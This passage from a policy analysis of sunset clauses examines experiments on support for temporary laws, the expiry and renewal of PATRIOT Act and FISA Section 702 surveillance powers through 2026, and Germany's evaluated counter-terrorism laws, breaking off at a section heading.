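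The paper concludes that a time limit increases support when people can compare it with the alternatives. But the third experiment, which tested this, had no group that could choose only between permanent approval and rejection. The nearest comparison is with the first two experiments, where 55.0% and 52.6% approved the permanent version on its own. In the third, 61.3% approved some version. Comparing separate samples is rough, but it suggests that offering temporary options gained the support of 6 to 9 more people in every hundred, while at least 35 who would have accepted a permanent policy chose a temporary one. Legislators who insist on a sunset clause may therefore more often limit a power that would have passed anyway than help pass one that would have failed.

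The participants also seemed to respond to a term's place in the list more than to its length. When the shortest term offered was six months, 12.6% chose one year, but when the shortest was one year, 32.5% chose that term. A government that wants a longer term could exploit this by leaving the shorter ones off the list.

Underhill and Ayres tested sunset clauses on 1,639 American adults in 2019. Each person read about one health bill with a liberal, conservative or neutral approach. The bill either had no sunset clause, would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, or would expire after five years unless a government department certified that it had worked.

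Sunset clauses did not increase support overall, but they made liberals more favourable to conservative bills, one of which increased the penalties for drug possession. On a seven-point scale, liberals' average support for these bills rose from 2.7 to between 3.2 and 3.3. Conservatives' support for liberal bills did not rise. The researchers had not predicted this difference, and the groups were small, so it needs to be replicated. An average of 3.3 is below the midpoint of the scale, so many liberals may have become milder opponents rather than supporters.

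The liberals also thought that a sunset clause made Congress less likely to keep a conservative law that had failed. But if Congress routinely renews such laws, people who accept a law because of its sunset clause get less protection than they expect.

### Measures already in force

The largest effect in the first Israeli experiment came from whether the policy was already in force, rather than from how long it was proposed to last. Approval was 59.2% for a new policy and 74.8% for an existing one. It did not differ significantly between policies that had been in force for six months (72.8%) and five years (75.8%). Among people who judged an existing policy, 73.0% supported making it permanent, almost as many as the 76.7% who supported extending it for a limited term.

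Motsenok and colleagues attribute this to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an arrangement because it is the current one. People usually give more weight to the possible losses from a change than to the possible gains. A legislator might refuse to create an interrogation power but hesitate to end it once interrogators are using it, because ending it feels like a loss. If six months is enough to produce this effect, shortening the first term will not prevent it.

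Motsenok and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the result. Participants had no information about whether the policy had worked, but they may have assumed that the government would propose an extension only if it had. That would be a reasonable guess rather than a bias. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same evidence of effectiveness, for example from a trial in another country. If people still preferred the policy when it was already in force, status quo bias would be the better explanation.

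It is uncertain how well these results apply to legislators, who bargain over amendments, follow party instructions and have to defend their votes. Motsenok and colleagues cite research showing that professional decision-makers have the same psychological biases as other people, but recommend directly testing how policymakers respond to temporary laws. Legislators often compare several versions of a bill, so the third experiment is probably closest to their situation. Legislators also know more about how often past powers were renewed, so they may give a deadline less weight.

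The Israeli experiments also used only one policy, in a country where temporary laws are common. Both the participants and the suspects were Jewish, and people might respond differently to a measure aimed at another group.

### Proving the effect for a single law

To show that a law passed only because of its sunset clause, a researcher would have to know how members would have voted on the same text without it. The clearest evidence would be a bill that failed and then passed soon afterwards with a sunset clause and no other important change, but few bills have that history.

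Without one, the researcher could count the members who said before the vote that they would oppose a permanent version. If a bill passes by 70 votes to 50, eleven such members could have defeated it, but five could not. The researcher would also have to check that these members did not win another concession, such as a requirement for a judge's approval.

Members' public statements are not always reliable. A member may threaten to oppose a bill they intend to support to win a concession, and a member embarrassed by their vote may later cite the sunset clause as an excuse. Private counts of likely votes, made by party managers before the government offered the clause, would be better evidence. If those counts already showed a safe majority, the clause probably did not decide the outcome.

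Even if the bill would have failed without the sunset clause, the government might have returned with a narrower permanent law. In that case, the clause let the government obtain a broader power in exchange for a deadline. Whether cautious legislators made a bad bargain then depends on how long the broader power lasted and how much more it let officials do.

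## The USA PATRIOT Act since 2001

Nine days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed in a newspaper article that any emergency law should lapse after two years unless Congress re-enacted it. *Sunsetting Judicial Opinions* (Katyal, 2004) reports that the House took up the idea and put a deadline in its version of the USA PATRIOT Act, although the attorney general, John Ashcroft, objected that nobody could guarantee "that terrorism will sunset in two years". Ashcroft hoped for no deadline, or perhaps a five-year one.

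Dick Armey, the House majority leader, estimated that much of the House support for the bill depended on its sunset clause. Majority leaders count votes, so his estimate is better evidence than one member's account of their own motives, though he was also defending the clause in public.

Section 224 of the final act set the deadline at 31 December 2005, just over four years away. It covered 16 sections of the surveillance title, including powers to intercept communications in terrorism cases, share intelligence within the government, seize voicemail, follow targets from phone to phone and demand records from third parties. Other sections of that title never had a deadline, including section 213, which lets investigators search a property and tell the owner later, even in cases unrelated to terrorism.

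By April 2003, Republicans in Congress led by Senator Orrin Hatch were trying to repeal the expiry dates, as Walker (2003) reported in *Sunrise, Sunset*. But repealing a sunset clause takes a new law, just as repealing a permanent power does, and the difficulty of passing one helped to keep the expiry dates in place.

### The three powers that stayed temporary

In March 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 sections permanent. As Lynch recounts, only three powers stayed temporary: sections 215 and 206 of the 2001 act, and the "lone wolf" rule, which Congress had added in a separate law in 2004. All three amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), under which a special court approves intelligence surveillance. The Congressional Research Service report *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) explains what each power did.

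Section 215 expanded the government's power to obtain business records under FISA. Before 2001, the government could obtain them from only four kinds of business: transport carriers, hotels and similar places, storage facilities and vehicle rental companies. It also had to give specific facts suggesting that the person in the records was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 let the government demand "any tangible thing", and at first officials only had to state that they wanted it for a foreign intelligence, terrorism or espionage investigation. For example, if agents suspected that a hotel guest was buying chemicals for a bomb, they could use Section 215 to obtain the chemical supplier's invoices as well as the hotel's register, whereas the old law covered only the register.

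Section 206 allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a person rather than a particular phone. Previously, a FISA order had to identify the phone or place under surveillance and name the company that would help, so a target could escape by switching phones. Under section 206, the court could order unnamed companies to help if the target's behaviour might prevent investigators from identifying those companies in advance. *What to Expect for the PATRIOT Act Reauthorization*, an article by the American watchdog group POGO, calls this a logical tool for intelligence agencies to want.

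The dispute over section 206 was mostly about safeguards. Police had been able to use roving wiretaps in criminal cases since 1986. But a criminal order must identify the target, and the people under surveillance generally learn of it within 90 days after it ends. A FISA order could describe a target without identifying them, and the law did not require the government to tell anyone afterwards.

The lone wolf rule came from the case of Zacarias Moussaoui, whom the FBI detained on an immigration charge in August 2001. Agents suspected him of planning an attack with an airliner and wanted to search his laptop. They concluded that they could not show he was working for a foreign power or terrorist group, as FISA required. The 2004 rule removed that requirement for suspected international terrorists who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Critics argued that the agents could have searched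 the laptop lawfully under existing rules.

### Ten deadlines

The table follows the powers through every deadline, mostly using the dates that Liu and Lynch give.

| Deadline | What Congress did | New deadline | Changes to the powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Extended all 16 sections and the lone wolf rule for about five weeks | 3 February 2006 | None |
| 3 February 2006 | Extended them for another five weeks | 10 March 2006 | None |
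| 10 March 2006 | Made 14 sections permanent and renewed the other three powers | 31 December 2009 | New limits on sections 215 and 206 |
| 31 December 2009 | Extended the three powers for two months in a defence spending act | 28 February 2010 | None |
| 28 February 2010 | Extended them for a year | 28 February 2011 | None |
| 28 February 2011 | Extended them for three months | 27 May 2011 | None |
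| 27 May 2011 | Extended them for four years | 1 June 2015 | None |
| 1 June 2015 | Let them lapse, then revived them on 2 June in the USA FREEDOM Act | 15 December 2019 | Ban on bulk collection under section 215 |
| 15 December 2019 | Extended them for three months | 15 March 2020 | None |
| 15 March 2020 | Let them lapse | None | The older law applies again |

Congress renewed the powers before eight of the ten deadlines. Of the 17 powers, 14 are now permanent and three have lapsed, including sections 215 and 206, which Congress had kept for more than 18 years.

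Congress renewed Section 215 seven times from December 2005 to May 2011, but only one of the renewals changed it. Four lasted three months or less and mainly gave negotiators more time.

The extra time was useful in 2006. Both chambers had passed renewal bills by July 2005, and the House approved a combined version on 14 December. According to Lynch, the delay came from a dispute over national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand certain records without a judge's approval, and the secrecy orders that forbid recipients to discuss them. After the two short extensions, Congress passed the combined version and a second bill on secrecy orders.

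These laws added several limits. The government now had to show the court reasonable grounds to believe that the records it wanted under section 215 were relevant to an investigation, although the law presumed relevance in some cases. Recipients could challenge the orders in court. Librarians had protested so strongly that people called section 215 "the library provision". Congress now required one of three senior FBI officials to approve any request for library, bookshop, medical or tax records. Agents using a roving wiretap also had to notify the court within ten days of starting to monitor a new phone or place.

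The next round of deadlines produced no comparable changes. In February 2011 the House approved a ten-month extension, but the Senate would accept only three months. On 26 May, with the powers due to expire at midnight, the Senate used an unrelated small business bill to renew them for four years. The House passed it at 7:56 p.m. President Barack Obama was abroad, so a machine signed the bill for him, the first time a bill had become US law this way.

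### What the 2015 act changed

By 2011 the National Security Agency (NSA) had been using section 215 for about five years to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had called each other and the date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The agency had begun bulk collection soon after the 2001 attacks, but the government did not rely on section 215 for it until 2006. The last four of the seven renewals therefore continued the legal basis for a programme that the public did not know existed.

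Members of the committees that oversee surveillance could learn about such programmes in classified briefings. Lynch writes that their oversight usually does little to inform the rest of Congress. Most members who voted in 2011 probably knew the text of section 215 much better than how the government was using it.

After Snowden's disclosures, the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required each section 215 order to use a "specific selection term", such as a person, account, address or device, and to limit collection as far as reasonably practicable. An order could no longer rely only on a broad area such as a state or postcode, or on the name of a phone company.

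The act also created a narrower way to collect phone records in international terrorism cases. The government had to convince the court that it reasonably suspected a number was linked to a foreign power engaged in international terrorism, or to an agent of one. It could then obtain records of that number's calls and of calls involving the numbers it had been in contact with. If a suspect's phone had been in contact with 40 others, and each of those with 40 more, one order could produce records involving up to 1,640 other numbers, far fewer than a phone company's entire list of customers.

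Under the narrower system, phone companies sent the NSA some records that it had no authority to receive. The agency announced this in June 2018 and said it was deleting three years' worth of records. It suspended the programme in August 2019 and deleted the call records it had collected. Congress had not voted to end the programme, and the next deadline was still four months away. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the agency to stop, but the technical problems were reason enough, and some commentators thought that changes in communications technology had made the records less useful.

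### The deadline and the disclosures

In the Just Security commentary, the American legal scholar David Cole argues that the USA FREEDOM Act needed both the sunset deadline and the disclosures about the bulk programme. The dates of the renewals fit his argument. Congress faced four deadlines between December 2009 and May 2011, before the public knew about the programme, and changed nothing. The public learned of it in 2013, but no deadline was close, and two years passed without a new law.

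Congressional leaders may also have waited two years because they knew the power would expire in 2015 and could put off a difficult bill until then. If so, the deadline may have delayed a reform that the disclosures would have produced anyway, but the timing alone is not enough to establish this.

The courts also put pressure on Congress. EFF, an American digital rights group, notes that two federal appeals courts found the bulk phone records programme probably illegal, one of them in May 2015, less than a month before the deadline. Simply extending the deadline would have left the programme open to further legal challenges, so even members who wanted to keep some access to the records had a reason to write a new law.

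The 2006 renewal is a partial exception to Cole's argument, because Congress limited section 215 without any leak about how the government was using it. The limits addressed dangers that were visible in the text, such as the power to demand a library's lending records. Opponents could not object to bulk collection in the same way because they could not learn from the text that it was happening. The record suggests that a deadline can lead Congress to correct a law's visible faults, but that secret uses of the law are likely to survive until someone reveals them.

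### The lapse of March 2020

In 2020 a deadline again followed damaging disclosures about surveillance, but this time Congress failed to pass a reform. An inspector general had found many errors and omissions in the FBI's FISA applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Savage (2020) explains in *House Departs Without Vote to Extend Expired F.B.I. Spy Tools* that majorities in both chambers wanted to extend the three powers. They disagreed about how far to restrict the FBI's use of FISA more generally.

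On 11 March the House passed a bill that would have renewed the powers for three years, ended the special authority to collect phone records and barred the use of section 215 to obtain location data from mobile phones. Senators from both parties thought the bill did too little to limit surveillance, and the Senate did not take it up before the powers lapsed on 15 March. The Senate then voted to restore the powers unchanged for 77 days, but the House left Washington without voting on that bill.

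In May 2020 the Senate voted 80 to 16 to pass an amended version of the House bill, according to JD Supra's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* (2020). The bill would have extended the powers until December 2023. Senators had voted 77 to 19 to add an amendment giving independent advisers a larger role in the surveillance court. On 1 June the House asked for negotiations, and neither chamber acted further.

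Both chambers voted to renew the powers, but they passed different bills and neither became law, so the powers expired. The deadline also did not lead to the wider reforms that most members seemed to want, including a larger role for the court's advisers.

As far as the government has disclosed, the FBI had never used its power to wiretap lone-wolf terrorists, so the power was easy to lose. Yet two days after it lapsed, in a Senate speech recorded as *FISA*, Thune (2020), a Republican senator, gave it as an example of the "several key provisions" that had expired.

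#### What the savings clause kept

The lapse returned FISA's rules on records to their text from before the PATRIOT Act. For a new investigation, the government can again obtain records only from the four kinds of business on the old list, and it must give specific facts about the person concerned. "Common carriers" on that list include airlines and bus companies but not phone companies. A new wiretap order can no longer require help from unnamed companies, so Liu thinks the lapse may have effectively ended most new roving wiretaps.

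The three powers can still be used in investigations that began before 15 March 2020, and in newer investigations of offences or possible offences that began or took place before that date. This is because section 224 included a savings clause, which none of the renewals changed.

The exception is wide because some FBI investigations have no natural end. The bureau keeps investigations open for years on groups such as al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, and on the Russian and Chinese intelligence services. Savage reports that the court can still approve surveillance of a newly identified suspect linked to one of these groups or services. The FBI could therefore use powers that lapsed in 2020 against someone who joined the Islamic State in 2026, but not against someone who formed a new group that year. EFF warned in 2020 that broad use of this exception would defeat the purpose of the deadline,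 and called on the court to limit it publicly.

#### How many orders followed

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, publishes figures on the use of these powers. The table combines the 2022 edition of its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities*, which covers 2019 to 2021, with the 2026 edition, which covers 2023 to 2025. "Identifiers" are the phone numbers and email addresses of targets and of everyone in contact with them. The table also includes pen registers, which record the numbers that a phone calls but not the conversations, for comparison, because the government's power to use them did not lapse.

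| Year | Business records orders | Identifiers collected under those orders | Pen register orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 61 | 66,719 | 22 |
| 2020 | 28 | 7,654 | 15 |
| 2021 | 11 | 23,157 | 10 |
| 2023 | 6 | 5,421 | 0 |
| 2024 | 8 | 63,260 | 1 |
| 2025 | 3 | 268,369 | 1 |

Business records orders fell by 95% between 2019 and 2025. Pen register orders also fell by 95%, although that power had not lapsed, so something else probably made the FBI use both powers less, perhaps greater caution after the inspector general's report. Business records orders fell faster in the first two years, by 82% compared with 55%, which suggests that the lapse also had some effect. The comparison is rough because the numbers are small. Investigators may also have used the two powers together, in which case losing one would have reduced the use of the other.

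Court refusals do not seem to explain the fall. The government filed 12 final applications for business records in 2021, and the court denied none of them, according to a Department of Justice report to Congress (2022).

The number of orders also does not show how much information each one can produce. In 2025, the government used three orders under the lapsed power to collect four times as many identifiers as it had collected with 61 orders in 2019, the last full year before the lapse. This does not mean it collected information on four times as many people, because one person can have several phone numbers and email addresses, and the total depends heavily on how many contacts a few targets have.

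ODNI has identified no orders from 2023 to 2025 under the older rules that now apply to new investigations, so all 17 business records orders in those years appear to have relied on the savings clause. The FBI may find the older rules, which cover only four kinds of business, too narrow to be useful, or it may be able to connect most of the cases it cares about to an investigation or offence that predates the lapse.

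#### What agencies could use instead

National security letters are the most obvious alternative to section 215. They let the FBI obtain phone and internet records, financial records and credit reports if the information is relevant to a national security investigation. The FBI issued between 8,865 and 11,158 letters a year from 2023 to 2025. One letter can contain several requests, and the Justice Department's figures for 2021 total almost 32,000 requests.

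These figures show that the FBI could get many of the same records through national security letters, but not that it switched to letters because of the lapse. It was already using them long before 2020. A rise in letters after March 2020, in the kinds of case that used to rely on section 215, would be evidence of a switch.

The letters also cover fewer kinds of record. They don't cover a shop's security video or a paper receipt, although the FBI can still use section 215 to obtain either in a case that qualifies under the savings clause. EFF points out that the government also kept other FISA powers and ordinary criminal investigative tools, many of which can come with secrecy orders. The loss matters most in a new intelligence investigation that has no link to an older case and too little evidence of a crime to use criminal powers.

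#### Where matters stand in 2026

Congress has not revived the three powers. The savings clause has no expiry date, so in December 2026, more than six and a half years after the lapse, the FBI could still use section 215 in older cases.

Section 305 of a bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026, would end the section 215 exception 180 days after the bill became law, according to a summary by Senator Lee's office (2026). In the House, the bill went to the judiciary and intelligence committees on 12 March (*Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, 2026).

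The same bill would renew Section 702 with new restrictions, so the future of the savings clause depends on a much larger dispute. Section 702 was still lapsed in November, when Guariglia (2026) reported in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* that its supporters were trying to attach a renewal to other legislation. If Congress renewed Section 702 that way without the rest of the reform bill, the savings clause for section 215 would stay in force.

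## Section 702 and its lapse in 2026

Section 702 of FISA lapsed on 12 June 2026, but almost six months later the intelligence agencies were still using it to collect communications. The collection continued because of how the courts had authorised it.

### How the power worked

Section 702 let intelligence agencies obtain the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a court order for each target. Every year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote a certification. It described a category of intelligence the agencies wanted, such as information on terrorism, and set rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court checked the certification against the statute and the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. If the court approved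 it, the surveillance could run for up to a year, and the government could order companies to help.

The judges approved categories and rules, while analysts chose the targets. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), there were about 349,823 targets in 2025. In February 2025 the court refused a new certification on drug trafficking because the rules on Americans' information were too loose, and it approved an amended version in April.

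The agencies could not target Americans, but they collected Americans' messages to and from the people they targeted. Suppose the National Security Agency targets an arms dealer in Dubai who emails a parts supplier in Ohio. The supplier's emails to the dealer enter the government's databases. If the dealer is relevant to an FBI national security investigation, the FBI may receive the emails too, and an agent can search for the supplier's name without a warrant. Most of the debate over renewing Section 702 has been about these searches.

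### The deadlines from 2007 to 2024

The Protect America Act of August 2007 first allowed this kind of surveillance, for six months. Congress extended it by 15 days and then let it lapse. The table shows what Congress did at that deadline and at the later ones for Section 702.

| Deadline | What Congress did | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| February 2008 | Let the Protect America Act lapse, then created Section 702 in July | Court approval of the rules before collection began, and individual orders for targeting Americans abroad |
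| December 2012 | Renewed Section 702 for five years | None |
| December 2017 | Extended it for less than three weeks, then renewed it until the end of 2023 | Court-approved rules for searches, and a record of each search term concerning an American |
| December 2023 | Extended it for four months | None |
| April 2024 | Renewed it for two years | New limits on FBI searches, but more companies and subjects covered |

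The 2024 act tightened some parts of the programme and widened others. It required FBI staff to complete yearly training and to opt in to searching Section 702 data rather than search it by default. A supervisor or lawyer had to approve each search for an American, and the Justice Department had to audit each of these searches within 180 days.

But the act also extended the duty to help to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. It added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence, which made the 2025 certification possible. Counting the act only as "renewed with new limits" would leave out these expansions.

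### FBI searches before and after the 2024 rules

The FBI made 119,383 searches for Americans' communications in 2022, according to the official fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The next table gives ODNI's figures for the following three years. The FBI's reporting year starts in December, and the figures count unique search terms, so repeated searches for the same email address count once.

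| Year | FBI search terms for Americans | Search terms for Americans at three other agencies | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 57,094 | 3,755 | 268,590 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 | 291,824 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 | 349,823 |

FBI searches fell by 90% between 2023 and 2024. ODNI attributed this largely to the changes in the 2024 act, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report*. The other agencies' searches more than doubled in the same year, so the FBI's fall must have been caused by a change specific to the FBI rather than a general loss of interest in Americans' communications.

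The new rules cannot fully explain the fall in searches, because the number had already halved between 2022 and 2023, before Congress passed them. The act became law on 20 April 2024, almost five months into the FBI's reporting year. At the 2023 rate, the bureau would have made about 22,000 searches in those months, four times its actual total for that whole reporting year.

That estimate is rough, because a few large batches of searches can distort the count. If an agent runs 50 searches together and one concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. Even so, the FBI had probably cut its searches sharply by early 2024. ODNI says the act "formally codified" steps the FBI had already taken to comply with the rules.

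The approaching deadline could still have prompted those earlier steps. Lauenroth expects officials to use a power more carefully when they need votes to keep it, and the FBI needed votes in 2023. But the surveillance court also reviewed the FBI's compliance every year and could restrict its searches or refuse a certification, so the bureau had a reason to improve even without a deadline. The figures don't separate the effects of the two pressures.

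The deadline's clearer effect was to turn internal FBI practices into legal duties, which a later director cannot simply drop. Searches rose by 34% in 2025 but stayed far below their 2023 level. Searches for evidence that the government must preserve or disclose in court cases, which the act still permits, rose from 113 to 1,081. The 2024 renewal restrained how the FBI used the data, but the programme that collected it kept growing, and the number of targets rose by 30% in two years.

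### How Section 702 lapsed

The two-year term ended on 20 April 2026. Some members of Congress wanted to extend Section 702 unchanged, while others wanted a warrant requirement for searches and a narrower definition of the companies that had to help with surveillance. Congressional leaders repeatedly proposed renewals that members could not amend, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). Congress then passed two short extensions that moved the deadline to 12 June.

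Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), an NPR report, describes progress by late May towards a compromise that would extend Section 702 for three years with moderate reforms but no warrant requirement. In early June, President Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence (DNI). Pulte ran the federal housing finance agency and had used that position to attack people the president saw as enemies. Democrats, including strong supporters of Section 702, feared he would misuse the surveillance for political ends and refused to renew it while he was the president's choice. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, also said the country did not need "a weaponized DNI".

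Early on 5 June, an extension failed in a procedural vote in the Senate. Seven Republicans, including Rand Paul, Mike Lee and Josh Hawley, voted against it (Knox, 2026, *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan plan blows up*).

The House rejected a short extension on 11 June. Most Democrats voted no, but 19 Republicans cast the deciding votes against it, according to *FISA 702 Defeated — For Now* (Dragu, 2026), an article in a conservative magazine. The House then left for a recess. That afternoon Trump nominated a federal prosecutor, Jay Clayton, as permanent director, but said that Pulte would still serve "for a short while". Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June, for the first time since Congress created it. Clayton's nomination did not settle the dispute, because Trump slowed the nomination down within a week, according to Roll Call's *Wrapup* (2026).

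EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), a statement by an American privacy group, blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. This explains why Congress was still arguing in June, but the compromise collapsed that month because of the appointment, which had nothing to do with how well the surveillance worked. The lapse therefore resembles the endings in Finn and Ip's case studies, where a political change mattered more than any new judgment of the power.

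The deadline let Pulte's opponents end the power by withholding their votes. Without it, they would have had to pass a law that Trump could veto.

### Why the surveillance continued

The law that created Section 702 has a savings clause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), any order, authorisation or directive already issued "shall continue in effect" until it expires. The deadline therefore ended the government's power to obtain new certifications but left existing ones in force.

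The surveillance court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center. They last a year, so collection can continue for about nine months after the lapse. The court approves categories of targets rather than names, so analysts should be able to add new targets within those categories. But the government can no longer ask for a new category, as it did for drug trafficking in 2025.

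The government still needs companies to cooperate, and its directives to them remain binding. A company that disobeys can face fines of $250,000 a day or more. The savings clause also keeps companies protected from lawsuits over their help. A company can challenge a directive in the surveillance court, but Goitein told NPR that the court must decide within 30 days.

The court considered a similar dispute in 2008, after the Protect America Act had lapsed. The government wanted Yahoo to obey a directive issued before the lapse, and the court had to decide whether it could still enforce it. That act's savings clause kept directives in effect "until their expiration". The court concluded that the clause preserved both the directives and the court's power to enforce them, and it ordered Yahoo to comply.

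A higher surveillance court upheld the order but did not discuss whether the lower court still had that power, so the ruling is a weaker precedent than it first appears. But the case for enforcement is stronger in 2026 because Congress strengthened the savings clause after the Yahoo case.

Some supporters of Section 702 thought even a small risk was too much. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but he called it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could remove by passing an extension. If a company had stopped cooperating during a legal challenge, the agencies could have lost information for days or weeks.

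The savings clause may also have made the lapse more likely. Supporters of renewal had warned that surveillance would "go dark" on 12 June, but the Brennan Center told members of Congress that it would not. Members who believed the Brennan Center could vote against an extension with less fear of blame after an attack, because they didn't expect to lose the intelligence. The vote is therefore poor evidence that Congress was willing to give up the surveillance.

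Section 702 expired in June 2026, but surveillance under it can continue until March 2027, so a count of lapses could use either date. A certification lasts up to a year, so collection can continue for almost a year if the law expires just after the court approves one, but for only a few days if the certification is about to expire. The savings clause for section 215 has no comparable limit because it depends on how long an investigation lasts.

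### What would change in March 2027

If Congress does nothing, the court will not be able to approve another year of collection when the current certifications expire. The government will then generally need an individual order for each target under the older part of FISA. To apply for one, officials will need the attorney general's approval and will have to identify or describe the target and give sworn facts about them. The court must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the phone or account to be monitored.

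The test for an individual order is much harder to meet for many targets. Suppose a clerk at a private shipping firm in Istanbul regularly receives emails about smuggled missile parts but does not work for a government or an armed group. Section 702 let the government target the clerk simply as a foreigner abroad who was likely to receive foreign intelligence information within an approved category. To get an individual order, the government would have to show that the clerk was acting for a foreign power.

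Individual orders cover far fewer targets than Section 702. In 2025 the government used them against an estimated 606 targets. If it obtained orders for ten times as many, they would still cover less than 2% of that year's Section 702 targets. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because ODNI may count one person with several email addresses as several targets. The attorney general can approve some surveillance without a court order, but mainly of communications channels that only foreign powers use, and only if the surveillance is unlikely to pick up Americans' communications.

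The agencies might replace part of the programme in other ways. On 6 June, two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to identify the targets it might lose and find other ways to collect information on them. They also suggested drafting an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. If such an order allowed similar surveillance, the lapse could replace a power limited by Congress and a court with one that depended mainly on the president.

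The lapse also removed a protection for Americans, because the part of FISA that expired contained safeguards as well as powers. Sections 703 and 704 had required the government to obtain an individual court order before targeting an American abroad. Before 2008, FISA did not require an order for surveillance carried out overseas.

### The attempt to renew it in the defence bill

Supporters of Section 702 tried again to restore it after the midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won the House. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the director of the CIA wrote to Congress asking it to restore the law and warning that delay would endanger people in the United States and troops abroad, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*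 that Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defence authorization bill before the new Congress met in January.

Some Democrats also wanted to act before January. Jim Himes, who was in line to lead the House Intelligence Committee, said that if Congress waited, "it's going to be a very different 702". He expected the new Congress to refuse to renew it without major changes.

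Opponents wanted to wait for the same reason. On 12 November, Demand Progress, an American campaign group, and 26 other organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center, asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defence bill. The groups argue in Demand Progress's *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) that Congress should openly debate and vote on reforms, and that the next Congress would be better placed to add a warrant requirement.

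The warning about delay was a weak reason to act in December, since collection could continue until March. The new Congress would have only about ten weeks from 3 January to pass a law, which was short given how long the argument had already lasted, and the court would also need time to approve new certifications. But Himes's comment suggests that the terms of the renewal mattered at least as much as the timetable, and using the defence bill would let the outgoing Congress set those terms.

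Congress had not renewed Section 702 by 8 December. On 7 December, Rosenberg (2026), in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*, described renewal as a possible part of a large Senate package that would also include the defence bill and government funding. House leaders preferred separate bills. They published the final defence bill on 8 December, according to Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*.

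Their funding bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would keep the government open until 19 March 2027. The surveillance certifications expire two days earlier. If Congress adopts the 19 March date without renewing Section 702, the new Congress will face another must-pass bill in the same week that collection is due to stop.

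## Germany's counter-terrorism laws and their evaluations

Germany is a good test of whether compulsory evaluation changes what a legislature does when powers are due to expire. In 2002 its parliament, the Bundestag, gave the intelligence services new counter-terrorism powers under a sunset clause and required the powers to be evaluated before they expired. It renewed most of them three times, each time after an evaluation, and made them permanent in 2020 after a fourth evaluation.

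### The powers granted in 2002

A coalition of Social Democrats (SPD) and Greens passed the Terrorismusbekämpfungsgesetz, or counter-terrorism act, within four months of the 11 September 2001 attacks. It let the domestic intelligence service demand records from four kinds of company. Banks had to disclose accounts and payments, and airlines had to disclose passengers' names and journeys. Postal companies had to supply names, addresses and details of PO boxes, and telecommunications companies had to show who had contacted whom, when and from where. The foreign intelligence service got the bank and telecommunications powers, and the military counter-intelligence service got only the telecommunications power.

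The domestic intelligence service could obtain bank and airline records only if it had factual indications of a serious danger, such as a group collecting money for attacks. It could obtain postal and phone records only if it met the test for a phone tap, which was evidence that someone was planning or committing certain serious crimes, or had committed them. The head of the service applied in writing and the interior ministry decided. The G 10 Commission, an independent body that supervises phone tapping, could overturn the decision.

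The government had put a time limit in its bill to ensure an evaluation took place. The Bundestag also applied the limit to a federal police power and wrote the duty to evaluate into the act. Unless the Bundestag acted again, the intelligence laws would return on 11 January 2007 to their wording of 31 December 2001. The act's changes to immigration law had no time limit.

### Four deadlines

The table mostly follows *Maßnahmen des Bundes zur Terrorismusbekämpfung seit 2001* (2017), a paper by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste). CDU/CSU is the Christian Democratic group, and FDP is the liberal party.

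| Deadline | Governing parties | Evaluation | Time from evaluation to vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | CDU/CSU and SPD | By the government, May 2005 | Almost 19 months | Renewed for five years, with wider powers |
| January 2012 | CDU/CSU and FDP | By the interior ministry with outside experts, June 2010 | 16 months | Renewed for four years, with some powers dropped and others widened |
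| January 2016 | CDU/CSU and SPD | By a research institute in Speyer, April 2015 | Almost 7 months | Renewed for five years |
| January 2021 | CDU/CSU and SPD | Government report, October 2020 | 30 days | Made permanent |

Parties' positions depended partly on whether they were in government. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2011), the interior committee's report on the second renewal, records the Greens voting against powers they had helped to create. The SPD opposed the bill in the legal affairs committee in September 2011 but supported it in the interior committee a month later, after a hearing with seven experts had led the governing parties to strengthen the duty to notify people whose records the services had obtained. The Left party voted against the bill.

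### The first evaluation

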